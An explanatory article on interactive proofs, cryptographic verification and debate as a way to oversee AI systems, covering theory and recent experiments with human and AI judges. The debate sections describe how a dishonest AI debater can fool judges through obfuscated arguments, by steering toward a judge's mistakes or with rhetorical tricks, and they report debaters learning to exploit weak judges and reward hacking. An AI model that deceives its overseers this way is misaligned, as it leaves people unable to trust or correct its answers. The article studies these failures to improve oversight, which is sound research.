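# Interactive proofs and cryptography as tools for verifying powerful AI systems

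## Provers, verifiers and what a proof guarantees

An interactive proof is a procedure by which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a mathematical claim is true. The prover may have far more computing power than the verifier, and the verifier has no reason to trust it. Computer scientists introduced the idea in the 1980s, and cryptographers have since built practical tools on it. AI safety researchers took an interest because people who rely on a powerful AI system, like the verifier, receive answers that they often cannot work out for themselves. Researchers have tried using these tools to check a model's answers, to prove which model produced an output or how a developer trained a model, and to audit models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay secret.

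### Completeness and soundness

An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that a reader checks line by line. If every line follows from the earlier ones, no doubt is left. In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, relaxed this by letting the reader ask questions and accept a very small chance of believing something false. László Babai independently proposed a closely related model the same year. He later presented it in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* as a fable about Merlin, a magician of infinite intelligence whom nobody trusts, and Arthur, a reasonable but impatient king who has to decide what to believe.

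The definitions now in use are short. In the version that Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, gives, there is a function f and an input x that both parties can see. The prover opens by sending a value y and claiming that f(x) = y. That claim is the statement. The two then exchange messages, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier may toss coins, and its running time must stay below some fixed power of the length of x. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

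- **Completeness.** For every input x, a prover that sends the right value and follows the protocol gets the verifier to accept with high probability.
- **Soundness.** For every input x and every prover strategy whatsoever, the verifier accepts a wrong value only with low probability.

Thaler sets "high" at two thirds or more and "low" at one third or less. The exact thresholds hardly matter, because the verifier can repeat the protocol with new random choices. If honest provers always succeed, the verifier can run it 40 times and reject on a single failure, which reduces a one in three chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in ten billion billion.

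The probabilities here come only from the verifier's own coin tosses. The definition does not assume that x is a typical input, that the prover is well-meaning, or that anyone understands how the prover works. By contrast, the usual evidence about AI models is average test scores. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), notes on an MIT lecture by Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, compares the difference to a risky operation, where the average death rate may be one in a hundred but the patient wants to know about their own case. Completeness guarantees only that some honest prover exists, not that anyone can build one.

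A small example shows what a verifier gains by asking questions and tossing coins. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs (networks of dots and lines) are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair. Instead, the verifier secretly picks one of the graphs by a coin toss, randomly shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about which one the verifier picked, so the prover is right at most half the time. The chance that a prover making a false claim answers 20 rounds correctly is therefore less than one in a million.

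Interaction helps only because the verifier's coin flips make its questions unpredictable. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the exchange would amount to an ordinary written proof. Thaler points out that a transcript may not convince anyone else, because a third party cannot tell whether the prover knew the questions in advance.

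### Freivalds' check

The main operation of a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds described one of the simplest probabilistic checks, which tests whether a matrix multiplication is correct. Suppose the prover receives two matrices A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, and returns a matrix C. The statement to be checked is C = AB.

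By the schoolbook method, working out AB takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 69 billion. Faster methods exist on paper, but Thaler notes that the asymptotically fastest one is not practical. Freivalds' verifier never computes the product. It picks a column r of 4,096 random numbers, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. In symbols, it tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

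Each of the three steps multiplies a matrix by a single column and takes 4,096² multiplications, so the whole check takes about 50 million. That is less than a thousandth of the work of recomputing the product.

If C is right, the two sides agree for every r, so completeness is perfect. For soundness, let the arithmetic be modulo a large prime p, which means that every number is replaced by its remainder on division by p. Write D for the difference C − AB. If C is wrong anywhere, D has an entry that is not zero, say in row i and column j. The check can pass only if row i of D times r comes to zero:

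Dᵢ₁r₁ + Dᵢ₂r₂ + … + Dᵢₙrₙ = 0.

If every entry of r except rⱼ is held fixed, exactly one value of rⱼ solves the equation, because Dᵢⱼ is not zero. The verifier drew rⱼ from p equally likely values, so it had a 1/p chance of drawing that one. A wrong C must also pass the check on every other row, so it gets through with probability at most 1/p, which is about 4 in 10¹⁹ for a prime near 2⁶¹.

For a small example of this check, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (3, 5), the verifier gets (167, 379) from A(Br) but (167, 384) from Cr, and rejects. The second entries always differ by r₂, so the verifier misses the error only when r₂ is zero.

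The verifier must draw r after the prover has handed over C, because a prover that knew r in advance could easily build a wrong C that passes. The check certifies only one product of two given matrices in exact arithmetic. Real networks also round their numbers and perform other operations between multiplications, and proof systems for whole models have to encode these steps separately.

Thaler presents a variant that uses a single random number s and fills the column with its powers, 1, s, s², and so on. Each row of Cr is then a polynomial in s, and the soundness error rises to at most (n − 1)/p for n by n matrices. This bound holds because two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, so they will very probably differ at a randomly chosen point. Nearly everything below relies on this fact.

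### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' check needs no conversation between prover and verifier, because the answer C is the whole proof. The sum-check protocol of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan is interactive, and it can verify a much wider range of claims. The prover claims that the values of a polynomial g in v variables add up to H when each variable is set to 0 or 1 in every possible way. That sum has 2ᵛ terms. With 100 variables, no computer could add them up, but the verifier needs only 100 short rounds and one evaluation of g.

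Thaler works through the polynomial

g(X₁, X₂, X₃) = 2X₁³ + X₁X₃ + X₂X₃,

whose eight values add up to 12. In each round the prover leaves one variable open, sums over the variables still to come, and sends the resulting polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that it fits with what came before, then fixes the open variable at a random value.

| Round | The prover sends | The verifier checks | The verifier draws |
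|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X₁³ + 2X₁ + 1 | Values at 0 and 1: 1 + 11 = 12, the claimed total | X₁ = 2 |
| 2 | 34 + X₂ | Values at 0 and 1: 34 + 35 = 69, the first polynomial's value at 2 | X₂ = 3 |
| 3 | 16 + 5X₃ | Values at 0 and 1: 16 + 21 = 37, the second polynomial's value at 3 | X₃ = 6 |
| End | Nothing | g(2, 3, 6) = 46, the third polynomial's value at 6 | |

Suppose a cheating prover faces the same draws and claims a total of 13. The honest first polynomial's values at 0 and 1 don't add up to 13, so the prover has to send another polynomial whose values do, for instance 8X₁³ + 3X₁ + 1. This agrees with the honest polynomial only at X₁ = 0. The verifier draws 2, so the prover must now defend the value 71, when the true value is 69. It sends 34 + 3X₂, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 71. The verifier draws 3, which gives 43 instead of the true 37. To defend 43, the prover sends 16 + 11X₃.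 The verifier draws 6, which gives 82, then computes g(2, 3, 6) itself, gets 46 and rejects the claim.

A prover that sends a false polynomial in one round must send another in the next, unless the verifier's random draw lands on a point where the false and honest polynomials agree. If the degree in each variable is at most d, each round has at most d such points, so the chance that the prover escapes detection over all v rounds is at most vd/p, where p is the number of elements in the field. Practical systems use fields of 2¹²⁸ elements or more, which makes this chance negligible.

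The verifier itself has to make the random draws and determine the final value of g. It gets everything else from the prover.

### From computations to polynomials

Sums of polynomials matter because logic can be translated into them, a technique called arithmetization. It starts with a formula built from AND, OR and NOT over variables that are true (1) or false (0). It then replaces "y AND z" with yz, "y OR z" with y + z − yz, and "NOT y" with 1 − y. The resulting polynomial gives the same results as the formula on zeros and ones, but anyone can also evaluate it at points such as (2, 3, 6) that have no logical meaning.

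The sum of this polynomial over all 0/1 assignments to its variables is the number of assignments that make the formula true. The best known algorithms for computing that number take time exponential in the number of variables. With sum-check, a verifier can confirm a claimed count in time proportional to the size of the formula.

Adi Shamir extended the method in 1992 to formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move such that…". "For every" becomes a product of the values at 0 and 1, and "there is" becomes the same expression as OR. The degree can double with each such step, so the protocol inserts extra steps that lower it without changing any value at 0 or 1. Deciding whether such a formula is true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input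 and no limit on time. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has an interactive proof. The converse is easier to prove, because a machine with polynomial memory and unlimited time can try every possible conversation, find the prover's best strategy and compute how often the verifier would accept. Together, these results give the theorem IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier.

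For comparison, NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short written proofs that a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, interaction and randomness let a weak verifier check many claims that have no such proofs.

The theorem has not stopped language models from hallucinating, although Gozon and Tian record the lecturers' informal remark that it should, since people ought to be able to verify the models' answers. They also record two reasons why it has not. The prover's messages are coefficients of polynomials, which look nothing like the text on which developers train language models, and many questions people ask a model are too ambiguous to have a defined right answer. The prover's running time is another obstacle. For the counting problem, it grows as 2ⁿ with the number of variables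 n, so an honest prover for large formulas remains hypothetical.

Narrower problems have what Thaler calls doubly efficient proofs, in which the prover's work is feasible too. One of his examples is counting the triangles in a network. For 1,024 nodes, sum-check takes 30 rounds, the prover sends about 90 numbers, and the verifier's work is proportional to the size of the table that describes the network. Research on proofs for actual AI models mostly concerns proofs of this kind.

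The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") shows that a verifier can check a proof without interaction by reading only a few bits of it. A prover can rewrite any conventional proof of an NP statement in a redundant format that is only polynomially longer. A verifier who reads a few randomly chosen bits will then accept every correct proof and reject any purported proof of a false statement at least half the time. The number of bits read does not grow with the length of the proof. Thaler compares the verifier to a lazy journal referee who looks at a few words of a paper and still has good grounds for confidence. However, the prover must fix the entire text before the verifier chooses where to look, and sending all of it would lose most of the savings. Cryptography offers a way around this problem, but it has a drawback.

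### Proofs that rely on hard problems

The protocols so far have statistical soundness, meaning the error bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. In 1986 Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau introduced arguments, protocols with a weaker guarantee called computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Convincing "proofs" of false statements may well exist, but a prover should have to break some piece of cryptography to find one.

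A hash function shows the difference. It turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of, say, 256 bits. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share a fingerprint, but for a good hash function nobody knows how to find two that do. A protocol that relies on this is safe only while that remains true. Nobody has a mathematical proof that it will, which is a concern when the prover may be a very capable AI system.

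**Commitments** are the simplest use of such assumptions. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. Suppose an AI developer publishes the fingerprint of a file that contains its model's weights and a long random string. The fingerprint tells outsiders nothing useful about the weights, a property called hiding. If the developer later opens the commitment by handing over the file, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check it. The developer cannot substitute other weights, a property called binding. The commitment does not establish that the file holds the model the developer's customers are using. Commitments also remove the difficulty with the PCP theorem, since the prover can commit to the long text and then open only the places the verifier asks to see.

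*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines **zero-knowledge** proofs as those that convey nothing beyond the correctness of the statement. In the standard example, the prover knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to prove that this is possible without showing the colouring. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, commits to the colour of each country separately, and lets the verifier pick one border. The prover then reveals the colours of the two countries on either side, and the verifier checks that they differ. They repeat the process with a new shuffle each time.

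If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must be bad, so on a map with 100 borders the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching the prover in each round. In the notes by Gozon and Tian, the number of rounds is the square of the number of borders, which is 10,000 here. The chance of fooling the verifier then falls below e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

The verifier learns nothing about the colouring, because it could have produced the record of what it sees without the prover's help. In each round it sees two different colours in random order. It could fake this by guessing which border it will pick, colouring just the two countries on that border differently, and starting again whenever the guess is wrong. Any NP statement can be translated into a question about colouring a general network instead of a map. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson used this in *Proofs that Yield Nothing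 But Their Validity* to show that every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists.

**SNARKs** ("succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge") combine most of these properties. The proof is short (succinct), it is a single message that anyone can check later (non-interactive), and its soundness is computational (argument). Thaler explains "of knowledge" with a password. Alice picks a password and publishes its fingerprint, and later wants to show that she is the person who published it. She has to prove that she knows a password with this fingerprint. Proving only that one exists would be pointless, since one may exist for every possible fingerprint. A SNARK proves that she knows one, and a zero-knowledge SNARK (usually "zk-SNARK") does so without letting anyone else learn the password and impersonate her.

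One common way to build a non-interactive proof starts from an interactive protocol such as sum-check. The prover commits to the polynomials the protocol uses. The Fiat–Shamir transformation then replaces the verifier's coin tosses with a hash of the messages so far, which removes the need for a live verifier. Cryptographers assume that the prover cannot control the hash's output.

The prover does most of the computation. Thaler estimates that naive implementations of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations. After a decade of engineering, general-purpose systems came into real use, mainly to prove fairly simple statements on blockchains. Proving still takes a lot of computation, especially for more complex statements, such as those about a large neural network.

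### Oracles and results that relativize

Complexity theorists often ask what would change if every party had access to an oracle, a function that answers each query in one step and whose inner workings nobody can see. An oracle can represent an outside database, or it can represent human judgment, which people can consult but cannot write down as a formula.

A result relativizes if it stays true when all the parties are given access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The easier half of IP = PSPACE relativizes, because a machine that searches through all possible conversations can make the same queries as the parties would. The harder half does not, and relative to almost every oracle the two classes are different. The proof of the harder half uses arithmetization, which translates a formula into polynomials piece by piece, and an oracle can't be broken into pieces this way. An oracle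 also answers only queries made of zeros and ones, while the verifier's last step in sum-check needs a value at a point like (2, 3, 6). One of the stated themes of Babai's fable is "new techniques that do not relativize". Complexity theorists welcomed these techniques because they got past a known barrier, but the failure to relativize is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace the oracle with a human judge, and it comes up directly in the work on debate between AI systems.

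### Reading a claim of proof

To evaluate a claim that an AI system comes with a proof, one needs to know exactly what statement is being proved, who or what the verifier still has to trust, and how much work the proof takes and who does it. For Freivalds' check, the statement is that C equals AB modulo p. The verifier trusts its own code, its source of random numbers and its copies of A and B. It performs 50 million multiplications, and the prover does no work beyond computing C. Whatever the choice of p, the statement doesn't cover whether B holds the weights of a safe model, or of the model that the customer ordered. The difference between the statement proved and the property people want is the specification gap, and its size varies considerably from one use to the next.

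## AI safety via debate and its comparison with PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each model for winning, and only one can win. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answers alone.

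The debaters are two provers with opposing interests, and the judge is the verifier. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also have to cover the beaches, the season and every other destination, but the debate follows only the line of argument that the debaters expect to decide the matter.

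Irving and colleagues wanted a second model because people overlook flaws. If a human judge can't see what is wrong with an answer, another model can point it out. The judge may not be able to tell whether the objection is sound either, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and the debate continues until it reaches something the judge can assess. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, two well-trained debaters should both end up telling the truth. They may even give the same answer, since nobody assigns them sides. Irving and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an empirical question that experiments have to settle for each setting.

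### One path through a game tree

To find out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A small formula shows how such a debate works. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and consider this statement:

There is an x such that for every y there is a z with (x OR y) AND (y ≠ z).

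Alice argues that the statement is true and chooses x and z. Bob argues that it is false and chooses y. They choose in the order x, y, z. The judge then puts the three values into the formula, and Alice wins if the formula is true.

She can always win by opening with x = 1 and then choosing a z that differs from Bob's y. The judge evaluates the formula at only one of the game's eight possible endings. That ending is informative because both sides played to win. Only three of the eight endings make the formula true, so a judge who sampled endings at random would get the wrong impression.

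The same reasoning works for any number d of alternating choices, which form a tree with 2ᵈ endings, or leaves. We can find the positions that are winning for Alice by working backwards from the leaves. A position is winning for her if it is her move and at least one of the next two positions is winning for her, or if it is Bob's move and both are. These rules match the meanings of "there is" and "for every", so the starting position is winning for Alice exactly when the statement is true. She can then force a win by always moving to another winning position, whatever Bob does. If the statement is false, Bob can force a win in the same way. After 100 moves, the judge inspects one leaf out of more than 10³⁰.

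Deciding formulas of this kind is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so debates of polynomial length can settle every PSPACE problem. They can't settle anything harder, because a machine with polynomial memory can search the tree of possible debates one branch at a time. Irving and colleagues summarize this as DEBATE = PSPACE. A judge who answers alone can solve the problems in P, and a judge who checks one model's answer can solve those in NP. Each further reply adds one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and only debates that grow longer with the question reach PSPACE.

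Their example of counting primes illustrates the theorem. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six. She has to say how many are in each half. If she gives the correct count of four for the numbers below 8, she must claim three for the numbers from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob points to that half, and she has to split it again. After four splits she is defending the claim that one particular number, say 15, is prime, and the judge checks it. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would need to follow 1,000 splits, do some addition and run one primality test.

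An honest Alice, however, would have to know the true counts, and the best algorithm cited in *AI safety via debate* takes roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps to find them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy and don't expect trainable models to solve every problem in the class. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation.

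### Why two provers, if one is enough

A verifier can check every problem in PSPACE with the two competing provers of debate, but one prover is already enough by the theorem IP = PSPACE. The two results have different proofs, and the difference matters when the verifier has to consult a person.

Suppose one step of the computation is "ask a lawyer whether this clause is misleading". The lawyer is then an oracle, and the single-prover proof fails because it relies on arithmetization. In a debate, the judge evaluates the formula only at one leaf, where every variable is 0 or 1, and can ask the lawyer there. The backwards marking of positions doesn't depend on the formula's internal structure, so it still works if the formula contains oracle calls. The debate theorem therefore relativizes.

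The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, concluded from this that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety (quoted in Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). The team reasons that the verifiers in AI safety are people, so a protocol has to treat their judgments as an oracle's answers. Two competing provers are enough for PSPACE whether or not the verifier needs such answers, but a single prover is enough only if the verifier can do without them.

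The team presents this as a heuristic and allows for exceptions. The algebraic methods can still be used when a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or formal proofs. Human judgment may also have some structure that a protocol can exploit, and Chen and colleagues use one such structure to do without the opponent. A relativizing theorem is also limited because it treats the judge as an oracle, whose answers are correct by definition. The debate therefore certifies what the judge would conclude, which may be false if the judge is wrong about the world, even when the debate works as designed.

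### How much the judge has to read

Because a human judge's time is scarce, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how little of a debate a judge can read and still decide correctly. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, counting bits of both the question and the transcript. They place no limit on how much the debaters can write.

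The main technique is a form of cross-examination. Suppose a logic circuit with s gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts this or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂ s bits to identify that gate and three more bits for its two inputs and claimed output. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

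Many PSPACE problems may have no circuit of manageable size. For these, Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob looks for a faulty step in it. The judge's computation takes only polynomial time, so the number of bits to read still grows only as the logarithm of the input length n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a logarithmic number of bits is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that is the same for all inputs of a given length.

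No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^q positions across all possible runs. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, each of the n bits must be among those positions, so q is at least log₂ n. For an input of a million bits, this lower bound is about 20. The paper gives the same figure for verification "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem", but its method does not guarantee this for every problem. If the judge's computation needs a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates, the method guarantees only that 63 bits are enough.

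Letting the judge toss coins barely reduces the number of bits it must read. A randomized judge that errs at most a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or about 17 when n is a million. The proof uses pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. For each pair, it constructs a single transcript that could arise on either input, with one debater honest in the first case and the other honest in the second. The judge can tell the two cases apart only by reading the differing bit. A judge who reads too few bits misses it for most pairs, and so gives the same answer to both inputs and gets one of them wrong. In a debate, the opponent already exposes errors wherever they are, as random numbers do in Freivalds' matrix check.

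### Imperfect debaters and judges

These theorems assume perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes. Chen and colleagues object that two real models may differ in ability or lack the right incentives, and that neither may be truthful. Irving and colleagues had proposed letting one model play both sides, which equalizes skill, but one position may still be easier to defend than the other. The theorems require that telling the truth wins, which depends on the judge, but they don't require either debater to have a truthful character.

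Perfect play is also a strong assumption. In the formula above, Alice loses a true claim if she opens with x = 0, because Bob replies y = 0. Training can at best approximate perfect play, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees it will get close. They describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, so that one can then win by lying again. A debater with limited computing power may also face an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw the debater can't find.

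Errors by the judge are more damaging than their frequency suggests. Suppose the judge misjudges only one of the eight endings and believes that the formula is false at x = 1, y = 0, z = 1. Bob now answers x = 1 with y = 0, and Alice has no winning reply. Opening with x = 0 doesn't help her either. Because Bob can steer the game towards the judge's one mistake, a true statement is judged false. High average accuracy on typical arguments therefore offers little protection if a debater can learn where the judge goes wrong. Irving and colleagues were particularly concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggested several remedies, including majority votes and training for judges.

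### Experiments with human and model judges

The 2018 paper included one experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from only four or six randomly chosen bright pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could pick misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them. A search algorithm with full access to the judge chose the debaters' moves, so neither debater was a trained model.

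| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's wins, liar free to change its claim | Honest side's wins, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The main result in *AI safety via debate* compares the first and last columns of percentages, which overstates the effect in one respect. On random pixels, the judge had to pick one digit out of ten, but after the liar's commitment it chose between only two. On the other hand, the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked. The judge also chose among ten digits in the middle column, so the gains of 11.5 and 15 points there are a fairer measure. Most successful lies passed off a digit as an 8 or a 9. *AI safety via debate* suggests that this may have happened because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater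 could not show a dark spot where an 8 should have a stroke.

More recent experiments use arguments in ordinary language and usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

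*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned sides in three short turns each. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, and each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the consultancy group started ten points higher, which makes the two changes hard to compare. The 57.6% accuracy after debate is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

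The same study tested the suggestion of using several judges. Weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly. When similar models discussed the case as a panel, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used detective stories with known culprits to test whether rhetorical tricks sway the judge of a debate. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, or to anchor the judge on an early claim. They applied each trick sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. Across 369 human judges, the tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6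 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but no single trick had a significant effect on its own.

This is good evidence that people don't judge debates on the merits alone, but weaker evidence that debate fails. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the trick, as debate relies on an opponent to do. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side, but they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, which suggests that pointing out a trick might help. Judges were also more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63% against 41%), but the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so differences between the stories could explain some of this gap.

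AI judges matter because a developer can't pay people to judge every debate in training. In one setting studied by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally. In the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped where the critic was better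 than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairings, the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. The authors acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule.

They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In theory, the extra rounds raise debate's power from the lower levels of the polynomial hierarchy to PSPACE. In this experiment, nearly all of the benefit came from one answer and one independent criticism, which corresponds to a low level of the hierarchy. However, the debaters had not been trained to debate, and the theorem assumes optimal play.

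Some researchers have begun to train debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues train a strong model on the verdicts of a fixed, weaker AI judge. They consider their result the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They also cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

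## Debate between models of limited computing power

The 2018 debate theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real models don't, and this can hurt the honest debater more, because winning requires finding the flaw in a false argument, which can take far more work than hiding one. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated in front of human judges, dishonest debaters could often exploit this difference.

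### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which step is wrong. He can honestly say only that each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If the judge checks one step, it will almost certainly be correct, and Alice will probably win. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

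Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody is known to have found them. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She splits her claim into two parts, that the number has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. One part must be false. If Bob could always tell which, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor, which would take about 1,000 correct choices in a row. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can factor numbers of this kind.

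The judge can't side with Bob whenever he insists that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, the two debaters disagree about how likely a complicated argument is to contain a mistake, and every step the judge checks seems fine.

Barnes and Christiano concede that in the RSA example Bob could probably convince the judge that Alice's way of splitting the question is suspicious. They were more worried about physics problems, because they believed they could construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports their answer, then defends the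 subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and fragile. One already had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only answers to problems in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short written proofs that a verifier with coin tosses can check. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE. They thought a judge could still trust an argument if it was short enough to search completely for a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if many steps were wrong. Later protocols build on one of these two kinds of argument.

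### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed the approach for short arguments in 2023. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. Their motivating example is a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and only people can judge what counts as right. Paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be too expensive.

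The protocol starts from written instructions for a thorough review of T steps, some of which involve asking a person about a passage. Alice drafts the contract and justifies it. The debate then works like the cross-examination over a logic circuit, with review steps in place of gates. Alice records the result of every step, predicting what people would answer, and Bob does the same review. If he objects to a step, the judge checks only that step, and Alice wins if her result is correct.

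Each honest debater's running time grows as T log T, so reviewing a contract twice as long takes a little more than twice the work. The judge still asks a person at most one question. If Alice reports the wrong outcome, at least one step in her record must be wrong, and Bob finds it by comparing the record with his own. This works even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because Alice has to write out the entire argument in steps that Bob can check. To defend her claim about RSA-2048 by trial division, she would have to list more steps than any computer could write down.

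The theorem covers every problem that a polynomial-time procedure can solve by consulting people. It also covers problems where such a procedure can only check a proposed solution, as with the contract, if the honest debaters already have the solution. If Alice wins against an honest Bob, the full review, with real human answers, would have approved the contract. The review's instructions may still overlook a problem, and the lawyers may be wrong.

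People also disagree with each other, so the paper includes a second protocol in which Alice gives probabilities. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to her estimate.

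Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long review. The paper measures this with a number K. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments needed grows as K², regardless of the review's length. Even so, with the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million human answers to settle one objection when K is 1. Other constants may well be better, but this theorem is far from a practical design.

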